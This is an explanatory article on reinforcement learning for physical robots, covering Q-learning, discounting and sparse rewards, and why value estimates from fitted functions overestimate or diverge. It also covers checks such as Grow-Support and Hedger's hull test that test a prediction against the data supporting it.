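# Safe exploration and checks on value predictions in robots that learn from experience

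## How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A robot that learns this way tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. It chooses actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, but these predictions can be very wrong in situations it has never met. Some safeguards test a prediction against the data behind it before the robot relies on it. Others address the problem of safe exploration by restricting the robot's movements while it gathers new experience.

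Predicting badly and acting harmfully are different failures in a learning robot. A robot with very poor predictions may only wander around, while one that predicts its rewards perfectly may still run into someone if the reward carries no penalty for it.

### States, actions and rewards

Smart (2002), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, gave a wheeled robot the task of driving to the far end of a corridor. The task is simple enough to work through by hand and has all the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

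The *state* is the learner's description of the situation at one moment. In the corridor it is three numbers: the distance to the end, the robot's position between the walls, and the angle between its heading and a point 20 metres ahead on the centre line. An *action* is something the robot can do next. Here it is a turning speed from −1 to 1 radian per second, because a fixed rule sets the forward speed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *reward* is the number that follows each action. It is 10 when the robot reaches the far end and 0 after every other step.

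The state must include everything that affects what happens next. Smart included the distance to the end of the corridor for this reason. Without it, the learner could not distinguish the stretch that gives a reward of 10 from a stretch that gives no reward.

A single reward is a poor guide to action, since almost every step in the corridor pays 0 whether the robot steers well or badly. What matters is the *return*, the total of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

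return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Smart set it to 0.99 for the corridor, where a well-steered trip takes close to 70 steps. A position 70 steps before the rewarded step is then worth 10 × 0.99⁷⁰, or about 4.95.

Discounting makes shorter trips worth more. With γ = 1, a trip that zigzags between the walls would be worth 10, the same as a direct one, but with γ = 0.99 each extra step lowers the value by one per cent. γ also determines how much distant rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the position 70 steps back would be worth about 0.006, so the reward at the end would have almost no influence there. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add the mathematical reason that discounting keeps the total finite when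 a task has no end. Smart gives a more intuitive interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the run stops at any given step, or one in a hundred when γ = 0.99.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A *dense* reward gives the learner useful feedback after nearly every action. Smart's example of a dense reward for the corridor is the distance to the nearest wall minus the distance to the end. This reward rises as the robot moves forward or away from the walls.

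Learning from a dense reward is usually faster, but writing one is harder. The designer has to know what the formula does in every part of the corridor and settle questions that may have no obvious answer, such as how much clearance from the wall should count relative to progress. Smart's formula gives a metre of each the same weight. A sparse reward is quick to write because it usually corresponds to a physical event, such as arriving or bumping into something. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, Smart and Kaelbling used a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of an obstacle course, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The robot in such a system normally has no access to the formula, so it learns the penalty for a collision by having one.

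Sparse rewards remain common on current robots. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as driving screws and plugging in cables. The only reward came at the end of each attempt, when a person marked it 1 for success or 0 for failure. Ignoring the discount, the value of an action is then the probability that the attempt will succeed.

Sparse rewards make learning hard to start. Until the robot first reaches the end of the corridor, every reward it has seen is 0, so it has nothing to learn from. If it picks its actions arbitrarily, it follows a random walk. Smart cites earlier work showing that the expected time to find a reward this way can grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

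### Value estimates and the Q-learning update

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The robot does not know the true Q-values, so it keeps estimates of them and improves these with experience. Once the estimates are good, the robot can simply take the *greedy action*, the one with the highest estimate.

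Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed, improves the estimates one step at a time. Each step of the robot yields four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r, and the next state s′. The learner then makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the value on the left with the value on the right". The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among all the actions a′ the robot can take in the next state. Adding the reward r to the discounted maximum gives the *target*, a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the *learning rate* α (alpha) sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate. Smart used α = 0.2, so each update moved the estimate a fifth of the way to the target.

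Suppose the learner divides the corridor into short segments, keeps its estimates in a table, and starts with every entry at zero. The robot drives to the end by the same route several times. On the first run every target is 0 until the last step, where the target is 10 and the estimate rises from 0 to 2. Nothing else in the table changes. On the second run the next-to-last step leads to a state whose best action now has an estimate of 2, so its own estimate rises to 0.2 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.40. The reward works its way backwards like this, one step per run:

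| | Last step | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 2 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After run 3 | 4.88 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| True value | 10 | 9.90 | 9.80 |

At this pace, the estimate for the position 70 steps back stays at zero until run 71. Xu and colleagues have their learner score a short sequence of movements as one action, so each update carries the reward back over many control steps.

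Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. The alternative is to wait until a run ends and use the total reward received as the target. Gammelli and colleagues describe the trade-off. Totals from finished runs are right on average but vary a lot from run to run. Bootstrapped targets vary less and are available immediately, even in tasks that never finish, but they include any error in the next estimate. In the table above, the "one step earlier" entry is too low after run 3 partly because it was updated from a neighbouring entry that is itself too low. Overestimates spread between entries in the same way.

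### Exploring, and learning from other policies

A robot that always takes the greedy action may never discover that another one is better, so it sometimes has to take an *exploratory action*, one that its current estimates do not favour. The most common scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action the rest of the time. Another scheme sets all the starting estimates higher than any possible value. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, so the robot tries them all. Exploration in a simulator uses only computing time, but on a physical robot each trial is a real movement.

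Q-learning always uses the best next action in its target, even when the robot explores by taking a different one. It is called an *off-policy* method because it learns about the greedy policy while the robot follows another. SARSA, a related method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot actually takes next. This makes it *on-policy*, so its estimates reflect how the robot behaves, including its exploratory mistakes. If exploratory turns lengthened the trip from 70 steps to about 80, SARSA's estimate for the starting position would settle near 4.5, while Q-learning's would still approach 4.95.

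Off-policy learning is attractive for robots mainly because it can use any experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it is wasteful to throw data away just because an outdated policy produced them. Smart chose Q-learning partly because the programmer may not know a good policy to train with. Xu and colleagues train their critic on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that includes the learner's own attempts, movements from a pretrained model and corrections from a human operator. Gammelli and colleagues caution that off-policy methods are more complicated, can be less stable and often converge more slowly in practice.

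An *online* learner updates its estimates while the robot acts, and the new estimates shape what the robot does next. An *offline* learner works from a fixed record of data. Offline learners are nearly always off-policy, because someone or something else produced the record, but an off-policy learner can also be online, as Smart's was. Many systems mix online and offline learning. Xu and colleagues' method practises online for a few minutes to a few hours. They contrast it with an earlier system, RECAP, which alternates between collecting data on robots and learning offline from everything collected so far. RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry.

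An online learner that overestimates an action's value will eventually try it and get a worse result than predicted, which corrects the error. An offline learner gets no such correction until someone runs its policy on a robot.

### Why a table is not enough

Q-learning can store its value estimates in a table when there is a finite list of states and actions. The estimates are then guaranteed to converge to the true values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. On real robots, distances, angles and motor speeds vary continuously, so the learner has to divide them into segments before it can look up a value in the table.

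Coarse segments can make a good policy impossible. Smart gives the example of a vehicle that should stop at the midpoint of a line. If the table divides the line into four equal segments, the midpoint falls on a boundary. The rule is "drive right" in the segment to its left and "drive left" in the segment to its right, so the vehicle moves back and forth forever. With five segments, the midpoint falls inside one where the rule is "halt", but the vehicle stops as soon as it enters that segment, near the goal rather than at it.

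Fine segments make the table too big. Smart considers a robot with 24 sonar sensors and reduces each reading to "near" or "far". Even this very coarse description gives 2²⁴ states, nearly 17 million. He estimates that a robot whose state changed 50 times a second would see at most 180,000 state-action pairs in an hour. It would need more than 93 hours to visit every state once, even if it tried only one action in each and never repeated a state. Smart's robot could not run for more than about six hours at a stretch.

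Smart calls even 180,000 "extremely optimistic". A robot has to move through space to change its state, many of the new states differ too little from the old ones to matter, and the robot passes through some places repeatedly. In the corridor, the robot made three decisions a second, or 10,800 an hour.

The solution is to replace the table with a function fitted to the data. The function takes a state and an action as input and returns an estimate, and the learner adjusts it so that its outputs move towards the Q-learning targets. Researchers call this *function approximation*. If the robot has driven through points 3.0 and 3.2 metres from the end of the corridor, the function also gives a sensible estimate for 3.1 metres, where the robot has never been. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the function needs far fewer numbers than the table had entries, and that the robot no longer has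 to visit every pair of state and action.

The part of a learning system that produces these estimates is called the *critic*. Today it is usually a neural network. Smart decided against using one in 2002 because networks of that time needed many examples before their outputs were useful, tended to lose what they had learned about one region while training on another, and gave no measure of confidence in a particular answer. He chose a method that stores the examples and fits a small surface to the nearby ones each time it makes an estimate.

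Finding the greedy action is harder when actions are continuous. With a table, the learner only has to compare the values in a row, but with a fitted function and a continuous range of turning speeds, it has to search for the highest point of a curve. Smart's program sampled a number of speeds and then narrowed its search to the best region. Xu and colleagues train a second network, the *actor*, to output movements to which the critic assigns high values. In both designs, the learner uses the critic's value predictions for actions that the robot may never have taken.

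The value predictions also have to be accurate. Seventy steps from the reward, an action that wastes one step lowers the value from about 4.95 to 4.90, so an error of 0.05 can hide the difference between a good turn and a slightly worse one. Smart found the same problem with a dense reward, in a simulated task of driving a car to a point on a line. The values flattened out near the goal until neighbouring actions differed by less than the errors in the estimates, and the learner stopped improving.

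Small errors of this kind slow the robot a little. Larger errors are possible because the convergence guarantee for tables does not generally extend to fitted functions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how estimates can diverge when a learner combines function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data, the combination that suits a robot best. A fitted function also returns a number for any input. If the robot has only driven the last 10 metres of a corridor, the function still produces an estimate for a point 30 metres from the end, and that estimate looks no different from the rest.

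## Why value estimates go wrong far from the data

Large errors in value estimates usually develop in three steps. First, the fitted function returns an arbitrary number for a situation unlike any in its data. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours estimates that happen to be too high. Finally, bootstrapping copies the excess into the estimates for other states. Each step causes some error on its own, and together they can produce an estimate many times larger than any return the robot could earn.

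### Fitted functions outside their data

A learner fits its value function by reducing the error at the points it has seen. This does not constrain the function at other points, so two functions that give nearly the same values on the data can differ greatly away from it.

Suppose the corridor robot has only ever driven the last 20 steps before the reward of 10. The true value k steps back is 10 × 0.99ᵏ, so the values in its data run from 10 down to 8.18. A straight line through the two ends of this range matches the true values to within 0.05 over all 20 steps. A quadratic curve that also passes through the midpoint matches them even better. In a longer corridor, the two functions give these estimates:

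| Steps before the reward | True value | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.04 | 9.09 | 9.04 |
| 70 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 5.23 |
| 200 | 1.34 | −8.21 | 8.25 |

The straight line predicts a negative return in a task that has no negative rewards. The quadratic's estimate at 200 steps is six times too high. It is also higher than the estimate at 70 steps, so a robot that used these estimates to choose its actions would drive away from the goal.

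Smart shows the same effect with locally weighted regression, the method he chose for fitting small surfaces to nearby examples. With training points between 0 and 5, the prediction follows the true curve closely within that range but veers away soon beyond it. Statisticians call this *hidden extrapolation*. It is easy to see on a graph with one variable but much harder to notice with several, because each value can be within the range of the data even when the combination is new. For example, a robot may have driven close to the left wall, and may have turned hard left in the middle of the corridor, without ever turning hard left beside the wall.

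If an extrapolated value is too low, the robot avoids the action and may miss a good outcome. The robot prefers actions whose values are too high, and the learner uses those inflated values in its updates.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Q-learning can overestimate values even when the errors in its estimates average out to zero, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large this effect can be.

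Take a state with ten actions that all have the same true value. Each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The average error of the highest of n estimates is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

This is 1/3 for two actions, 9/11 (about 0.82) for ten, and about 0.98 for a hundred. If the errors range from −ε to ε, the result is ε times as large. This effect is called *maximisation bias*.

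The bias is greatest when all the actions are equally good and disappears when the best action leads by too much for any error to change which one ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz expected robot navigation to be close to the worst case, since many small movements lead to places of roughly equal value. They expected less bias in games, where few moves are good. Their formula also assumes the errors are independent. A fitted function tends to make similar errors for similar actions, which changes the size of the bias in ways they found hard to calculate.

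Maximisation also steers the learner towards actions it has little data on. Suppose nine of the ten actions are well tested, with errors of at most 0.1, and the tenth is untested, with an error anywhere between −5 and 5. The untested action has the highest estimate almost half the time. When it does, that estimate is too high by about 2.5 on average.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the average excess of 9/11 adds 0.81 to the target for the state before. That state passes on its own excess, and choosing the highest estimate there adds another one. If this happens at every step, the total excess b settles where

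b = γ (b + 9/11), so b = γ × (9/11) / (1 − γ) = 81

In the corridor, the excess would reach about 41 after 70 steps. If the estimate for the last step is correct at 10, the estimate for 70 steps earlier would be about 46 instead of 4.95, so the start of the corridor would look far more valuable than the end.

To guide a robot to a goal, the value estimates have to rise along the way. Thrun and Schwartz showed that Q-learning is expected to fail if the goal reward is 1, every step adds an overestimate c, and the discount factor γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). For a goal reward of 10, the average error of 9/11 is equivalent to c = 0.082, so the limit on γ is about 0.92. With a lower γ, errors would accumulate less, but a reward 70 steps away would be almost worthless.

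A single overestimate can be enough to put the values in the wrong order. Thrun and Schwartz considered a learner that gets every later value on the path right and overestimates only the first. For a 70-step path with ten actions, the errors in the fitted function must stay below 0.66 per cent of the goal reward, whatever the discount factor. In the corridor, that limit is 0.066.

One study tested its theory of value-estimation errors on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot had five actions and received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The study compared six function approximators. The most successful one, which fitted local polynomials to stored examples, still failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98. Two others never did better than random behaviour. One of the weaker designs often gave values that were too high by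 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. Checking the estimates against that limit would have exposed the error.

Bootstrapping can also make errors grow even when there is no choice of action. In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994) gave an example with two states. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has one adjustable weight, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Setting w to zero would make both estimates correct.

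Suppose w starts at 1 and the learner has data only from the first state. The target for that state is the discounted value of the second, 0.99 × 2, or 1.98. To match it, the learner raises w to 1.98. The second state's estimate is 2w, so it rises to 3.96, and the next target for the first state is 3.92. Each update multiplies w by 2γ, so after ten updates w is about 926.

A table would avoid this problem. The first entry would move to 1.98 and stay there, because changing it would leave the second entry at 2. With a shared weight, each update toward the target also moves the target away.

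Tsitsiklis and Van Roy refitted both states at once, choosing the w with the smallest total squared error. The second state now slows the growth of w, because its target is slightly below its current estimate. Each update multiplies w by 6γ/5, so w still grows without limit whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, it becomes 5.6 times as large in ten updates. Having data from both states therefore does not guarantee that the estimates stay bounded.

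The proportion of examples from each state also matters. At γ = 0.99, the weight shrinks only if the learner has at least 25 examples of the second state for each example of the first. A robot running this task would easily collect that many, since it would stay in the second state until the run ended. Data from another source could contain any mixture of the two states, which is one reason off-policy data make divergence more likely.

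### Boyan and Moore's experiments

Boyan and Moore's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* showed that value estimates could diverge even on simple tasks with good data. The program had an exact model of each task, with no randomness, and learned from a fixed sample of states. It estimated costs instead of rewards, so lower values were better.

*Smooth value iteration* starts with a cost of zero for every sample state and repeats two steps. First, it fits a function to the current costs. Then, for each sample state, it adds the cost of each action to the fitted cost of the state that action leads to, and keeps the lowest total as the new cost. This is bootstrapping with a fitted function, much as in Q-learning.

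Boyan and Moore reported results for three tasks:

- In the *gridworld*, the state is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The program moves in steps of 0.05 up, down, left or right, at a cost of 0.5 per step, until it reaches the top right corner.
- The *puddle world* is the same square with two oval puddles that are costly to step through.
- In *car-on-the-hill*, a car with a weak engine has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The cost jumps abruptly between states where the car is just fast enough to climb directly and states where it has to reverse first.

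They tried four function approximators: linear regression, quadratic regression, locally weighted regression and a neural network. "Good" in the table means the function represented the costs accurately at every stage and reached the right answer. "Lucky" means it fitted the intermediate stages badly but still ended with an optimal policy. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted | Neural network |
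|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Lucky | Diverged | Good | Lucky |
| Puddle world | – | – | Diverged | Diverged |
| Car-on-the-hill | – | – | Good | Diverged |

The quadratic result is surprising because the true cost in the gridworld is a plane, 20 − 10x − 10y, which a quadratic function can represent exactly. The problem arose in the intermediate stages of the calculation. After ten rounds, for example, the calculation covers only ten steps, so the correct cost is 5 for every state more than ten steps from the goal. The surface at that stage is a large plateau that drops to zero near one corner, which a quadratic function cannot represent exactly.

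A quadratic function cannot be flat across most of the square and bend down at only one corner, so the closest fit also bends down at the opposite corner and makes the estimated costs there too low. In the next round, states near that corner appear to have a lower-cost route that leads farther from the goal, so the program lowers their estimated costs as well, and the dip deepens with every round. Boyan and Moore call the resulting policy "anti-optimal" because it moves away from the goal.

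Linear regression fitted the data less closely than quadratic regression in every round, yet it reached an optimal policy after more than 500 rounds. A close fit to the current targets therefore does not rule out divergence. Locally weighted regression could represent the final costs in the puddle world almost perfectly, but it consistently diverged when it had to learn them by bootstrapping.

*Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* describes a later measure of this problem, the *inherent Bellman error*, which is how badly a family of functions can fail to represent the result of one update to any of its members. Value iteration may diverge when this error is unbounded. A family can contain the correct value function and still have a large inherent error, as the quadratic functions do in the gridworld.

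These experiments involved little extrapolation in the ordinary sense. The gridworld sample had 256 states chosen at random from the whole square, and the model supplied the exact result of every action. A robot with gaps in its data faces the same instability and must also extrapolate.

### Grow-Support

Boyan and Moore proposed Grow-Support, an algorithm that fits its value function only to states whose costs it has confirmed. This set of states, called the *support*, starts with only goal states, whose cost is zero.

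The program then tests the other sample states. For each one, it tries every action and then simulates following the current greedy policy, which is called a *rollout*. If the rollout reaches the goal at no more than the predicted cost, plus a small tolerance, the state joins the support. Its stored cost is the action's cost plus the actual cost of the rollout. The program refits the function and repeats until it can add no more states.

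Errors cannot build up as they do in smooth value iteration, because the stored costs come from completed runs. The function may extrapolate far beyond the support, but the program checks each extrapolation before learning from it. Where the extrapolation is right, the support grows quickly. With quadratic regression in the gridworld, the support grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256 in three rounds. With locally weighted regression in the puddle world, it included all but three states within five rounds.

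Grow-Support, using a neural network on the car-on-the-hill task, stopped after 14 rounds and left out 50 states near the jump in cost. Its policy was optimal within the support, and it could list the states where it had failed, which a diverging learner cannot do. Boyan and Moore found that Grow-Support took no more computing time than value iteration and often much less.

The main drawback of checking value estimates with rollouts on robots is the need for a simulator that can start from any sample state. Smart assumed that his robot had no such model. Without one, each rollout would be a physical run, and someone would first have to put the robot in the right position at the right speed. If outcomes were random, each test would also take more runs, because a single run could not confirm an average cost.

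### Averaging methods

Restricting the functions the learner can fit can also prevent divergence. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that many bootstrapping methods converge with function approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts a value by averaging the k closest examples.

As Smart explains the condition, the approximator must never enlarge the difference between two sets of targets. Suppose two learners have estimates that differ by at most 1. After one round of bootstrapping, their targets differ by at most γ, which is 0.99 here. If fitting a function to the targets never enlarges this difference, the difference between the learners' estimates shrinks by at least one per cent in each round. After 100 rounds it is at most 0.37. Both learners approach the same answer, whatever estimates they started with.

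Gordon calls the methods that satisfy this condition *averagers*. Their predictions are weighted averages of the target values, plus a fixed offset, so raising one target by 1 never raises a prediction by more than 1. By contrast, if a straight line passes through the values at 0 and 1 metre, raising the value at 1 metre by 1 raises the prediction at 5 metres by 5. The shared weight in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example also amplifies changes, because raising the first state's estimate by 1 raises the second's by 2. Locally weighted regression can continue a slope past the last data point, so it also lacks Gordon's guarantee.

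An averager that converges can still give wrong estimates. In the corridor example, the recorded values lie between 8.18 and 10, so a plain average of them does too. At 200 steps from the reward, the estimate would be at least six times the true value of 1.34. Averaging keeps the error from growing without limit, but a robot could still act on the overestimate.

### Sutton's reply

A year after Boyan and Moore's paper, Sutton reported in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that he had succeeded on all three of their control tasks. He also succeeded on a harder one, in which a two-link arm with a motor only at its middle joint has to swing itself upright like a gymnast on a bar.

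Sutton used a CMAC, a function approximator that covers the state space with several overlapping grids. Each state falls into one cell of each grid, and the estimate combines the numbers stored in those cells. In the puddle world he used five grids of 25 cells each. Changing the estimate for one state affects only states that share a cell with it, so distant estimates stay the same. Smart notes that a CMAC behaves essentially like an averager, which would help to explain why it did not diverge.

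Sutton also changed where the data came from. Boyan and Moore had used a model to update value estimates at a fixed set of states, while Sutton's program learned online, without a model, and updated the estimates at the states it visited on complete runs. In the two-state example, this kind of sampling supplies enough data from the second state to bring the weight down.

Sutton used a different function approximator, a different source of data and the on-policy method SARSA all at once, so the results show that the combination worked on these tasks but not how much each part contributed.

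Sutton also disputed that learning from completed runs was the answer. In his version of SARSA, a setting called λ (lambda) controls how much each update relies on actual outcomes. At λ = 0 the learner bootstraps after every step, and at λ = 1 it uses only the rewards that follow. Across four tasks, performance was best at values in between and worst at λ = 1. Sutton did not run Grow-Support, which checks predictions with rollouts in a simulator without randomness, so his result counts more directly against learning from the total rewards of ordinary, exploratory runs than against Grow-Support.

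### Learning from a fixed record

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested what happens when a neural-network critic learns offline. They use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of unfamiliar states and actions, and they trace it to three causes:

- *Absent data*: The target needs the value of an action that is missing from the record, so the critic has to guess.
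- *Model bias*: If outcomes are partly random, a limited record misstates how often each one occurs.
- *Training mismatch*: The critic fits common situations in the record best, but the learned policy may mostly encounter rare ones.

Giving more weight to relevant examples can reduce the mismatch, but it cannot supply an example that the record does not contain.

The main experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, an off-policy method with an actor and a critic. In each experiment, one DDPG learner controlled the robot and another learned from the resulting data without acting. Fujimoto and colleagues created the data in three ways.

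In the *final buffer* experiment, the first learner trained for a million steps with large random changes to its actions, and the second learned from the complete record of that training. The random changes were meant to give the record wide coverage, but the second learner's value estimates were highly unstable and it performed worse than the first.

In the *concurrent* experiment, both learners trained side by side, using the same algorithm on the same growing record. They differed only in their starting networks and in which one controlled the robot. The learner in control had stable value estimates. The other learner's estimates diverged, and it performed much worse in every trial. Only the learner in control could correct its overestimates by acting on them. The other learner overestimated different actions, which the one in control had no particular reason to try.

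In the *imitation* experiment, a fully trained policy supplied a million steps of expert behaviour. The second learner could have done well by copying the expert, but it soon switched to actions the expert had never taken. Its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Because the data contained only the expert's actions, the critic had no examples of other actions leading to worse results.

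These results also depend on the DDPG algorithm, and the hopping robot existed only in simulation, but later work supports the explanation. In *Frictional Q-Learning*, Kim and Lee (2026) repeated the imitation set-up on several simulated robots with two methods that favour actions similar to those in the record. Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy mostly performed about as well as the policies that supplied the data, and Kim and Lee's new method did better than most of those policies. Keeping the learner near its data prevented the collapse, as expected if extrapolation was the cause.

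More data also helped in most of Kim and Lee's online experiments. When they cut the replay buffer from a million steps to 100,000, the final score fell on four of five simulated robots, including a drop from 3,371 to 2,271 on the hopping robot. On the fifth robot, the score rose slightly, from 11,429 to 11,939.

### How the discount factor magnifies errors

Kim and Lee also give an upper limit on the error that comes from having an incomplete record:

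largest error ≤ [ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] × D

R is the size of the largest possible reward, positive or negative. For each action in each state, D measures the difference between the outcome probabilities in the record and the true ones, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. The formula uses the largest difference found anywhere in the task.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a mistake about the next state can make the estimates of all later rewards wrong. The other appears because a similar mistake can occur at every later step, much as the overestimate of 9/11 accumulated to 81. Together they multiply the error by 100 at γ = 0.9 and by 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Kim and Lee credit earlier work with identifying this scaling.

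The limit is very loose in practice. With the corridor's reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, it is 200,000 × D. But if no reward exceeds 10 in size, every true value lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Two values in that range differ by at most 2,000, so the formula adds information only when D is below 0.01. It also assumes that the learner calculates its values exactly from the record, so it doesn't account for the errors of a fitted function.

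If an action is missing from the record, D equals 1, because Kim and Lee's calculation replaces the action's unknown outcome with an artificial end state. A single untried action in one state therefore makes the limit uninformative for the whole task, even where the robot has plenty of data.

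## Checking that the data support a prediction

Kim and Lee's error limit covers a whole task at once, but a robot needs a test that it can apply to each prediction separately. A *support check* tests whether the learner has enough data near a state and action to justify its value estimate. There are three ways to judge this:

- *Region*: whether the new point lies inside the area that the data surround.
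- *Proximity*: whether the learner has data close to the point.
- *Uncertainty*: whether the model gives any sign that its own prediction is unreliable.

The three checks can give different results. Suppose a robot has data from 1, 2, 9 and 10 metres from the end of a corridor. A point at 5.5 metres is within the range of the data but 3.5 metres from the nearest data. A point at 10.5 metres is outside the range but only half a metre from the nearest data. A model's estimated uncertainty may be low at either point even when its prediction is wrong.

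### Locally weighted regression

Smart's learner stores every example it has seen, each with its state, action and current value estimate. To predict the value at a new point, the *query*, it uses locally weighted regression:

1. It measures the distance d from the query to each stored example.
2. It gives each example a weight of e^(−(d/h)²), so nearer examples count for more.
3. It fits a flat surface to the weighted examples. With one input variable, this is a straight line.
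4. It reads the value of the surface at the query and then discards the surface.

The *bandwidth* h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. An example at distance h has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2h has a weight of 0.018. If the bandwidth is very small, the prediction depends almost entirely on the nearest example, and if it is very large, every query gets the same surface, fitted to all the data. Smart's program chooses the bandwidth by leaving out each stored example in turn and finding the setting that best predicts the missing values from the rest.

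Smart illustrates the weighting with five points: (1, 2), (4, 4), (5, 4), (6, 4) and (9, 2). With equal weights, the best-fitting line is flat at 3.2. Halving the weights of the two outer points raises it to 3.71, closer to the three middle points.

The distances depend on the units. In the corridor, the distance to the end varies by many metres, while the turning speed ranges only from −1 to 1. Without rescaling, a metre of travel would count as much as half the range of turning speeds.

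Using every stored example for every prediction takes too much computing, so the program uses only the k nearest ones. Fitting a flat surface requires at least one more example than there are variables. For the corridor, with three state variables and one action, k must be at least 5.

### Hedger's hull test

*Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2000) introduced Hedger, an algorithm that adds to locally weighted regression a check that the query point lies within the region covered by the data. The natural boundary for that region is the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

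Exact hulls are expensive to compute. Smart cites a method whose running time grows with n² for n points in four dimensions and with n⁵ in ten. Hedger therefore uses an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, which the statistician Cook calls the *independent variable hull*. A query x passes if

x′(X′X)⁻¹x ≤ the largest diagonal entry of X(X′X)⁻¹X′

X is a table with a row for each of the k nearest examples and a column for each variable, plus a column of ones so that the surface need not pass through zero. The query x has the same layout, and the prime mark means that rows and columns are swapped. The matrix on the right is the *hat matrix*. Its diagonal entries are the examples' own scores under the formula on the left, so a query passes if it scores no higher than the highest-scoring example.

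With one variable, the score simplifies to

score = 1/n + (x − m)² / S

where n is the number of examples, m is their mean and S is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. For data at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and S is 10. The examples at 1 and 5 have the highest score, 0.2 + 4/10 = 0.6, which sets the limit. A query at 4.5 scores 0.425 and passes, while one at 6 scores 1.1 and fails.

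With several variables, the ellipse tilts to follow the data, so it can detect hidden extrapolation. For example, if the data are the five points (−2, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 2), their highest score is 0.7. A query at (2, −2) scores 8.7 and fails, even though the data include a point whose first value is 2 and another whose second value is −2.

The ellipse is larger than the exact hull, and its centre is the mean of the data. If the examples are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4 and the farthest example is 6 away. The test then accepts any query from −2 to 10, including those well below the lowest example.

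A bigger problem is that the test ignores gaps. For the corridor data at 1, 2, 9 and 10 metres, the limit is 0.56:

| Query | Score | Hull test | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.25 | Passes | 3.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.50 | Passes | 0.5 |
| 10.5 | 0.63 | Fails | 0.5 |

The query in the middle of the gap gets the lowest possible score because the formula measures distance from the mean, not from the data. An exact hull would accept the query too. Smart gives a two-dimensional example in which the data form a C and the hull includes the empty space inside the C. A more complicated shape could exclude that space, but Smart points out that it would be easy to find another arrangement of data for which that shape would fail.

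### Distance and density

Smart considered two other tests, one based on the distance from the query to the nearest example and the other on the density of examples around the query. Either would detect the gap in the corridor data. The density test is stricter because one stray example near the query is not enough to pass it. Smart preferred the hull because a query is either inside or outside it, so no threshold has to be set in advance.

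A distance threshold came in anyway, as a way to save computing. Examples with very small weights barely affect the fitted surface, so Smart suggested ignoring any whose weight is below a minimum κ (kappa). This limits the distance to

d ≤ h √(ln(1/κ))

For κ = 0.01, the cut-off is about 2.15 times the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 1 metre, the query at 5.5 metres has no examples within about 2.15 metres, so Hedger cannot collect the k examples it needs and rejects the query, which the hull test alone would accept.

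It does so only if the bandwidth is suitable. With a bandwidth of 3 metres, the cut-off grows to 6.4 metres, all four examples fall within it, and the query passes again. Choosing a large bandwidth means assuming that the values change smoothly over long distances, and the reliability of the check depends on that assumption.

### Hulls and camera images

The corridor has four variables, whereas the critic in *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes in three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. That is 451,584 numbers, not counting the robot's joints and planned movements. Hedger's formula would need at least that many neighbouring examples for each query, because X′X has no inverse with fewer.

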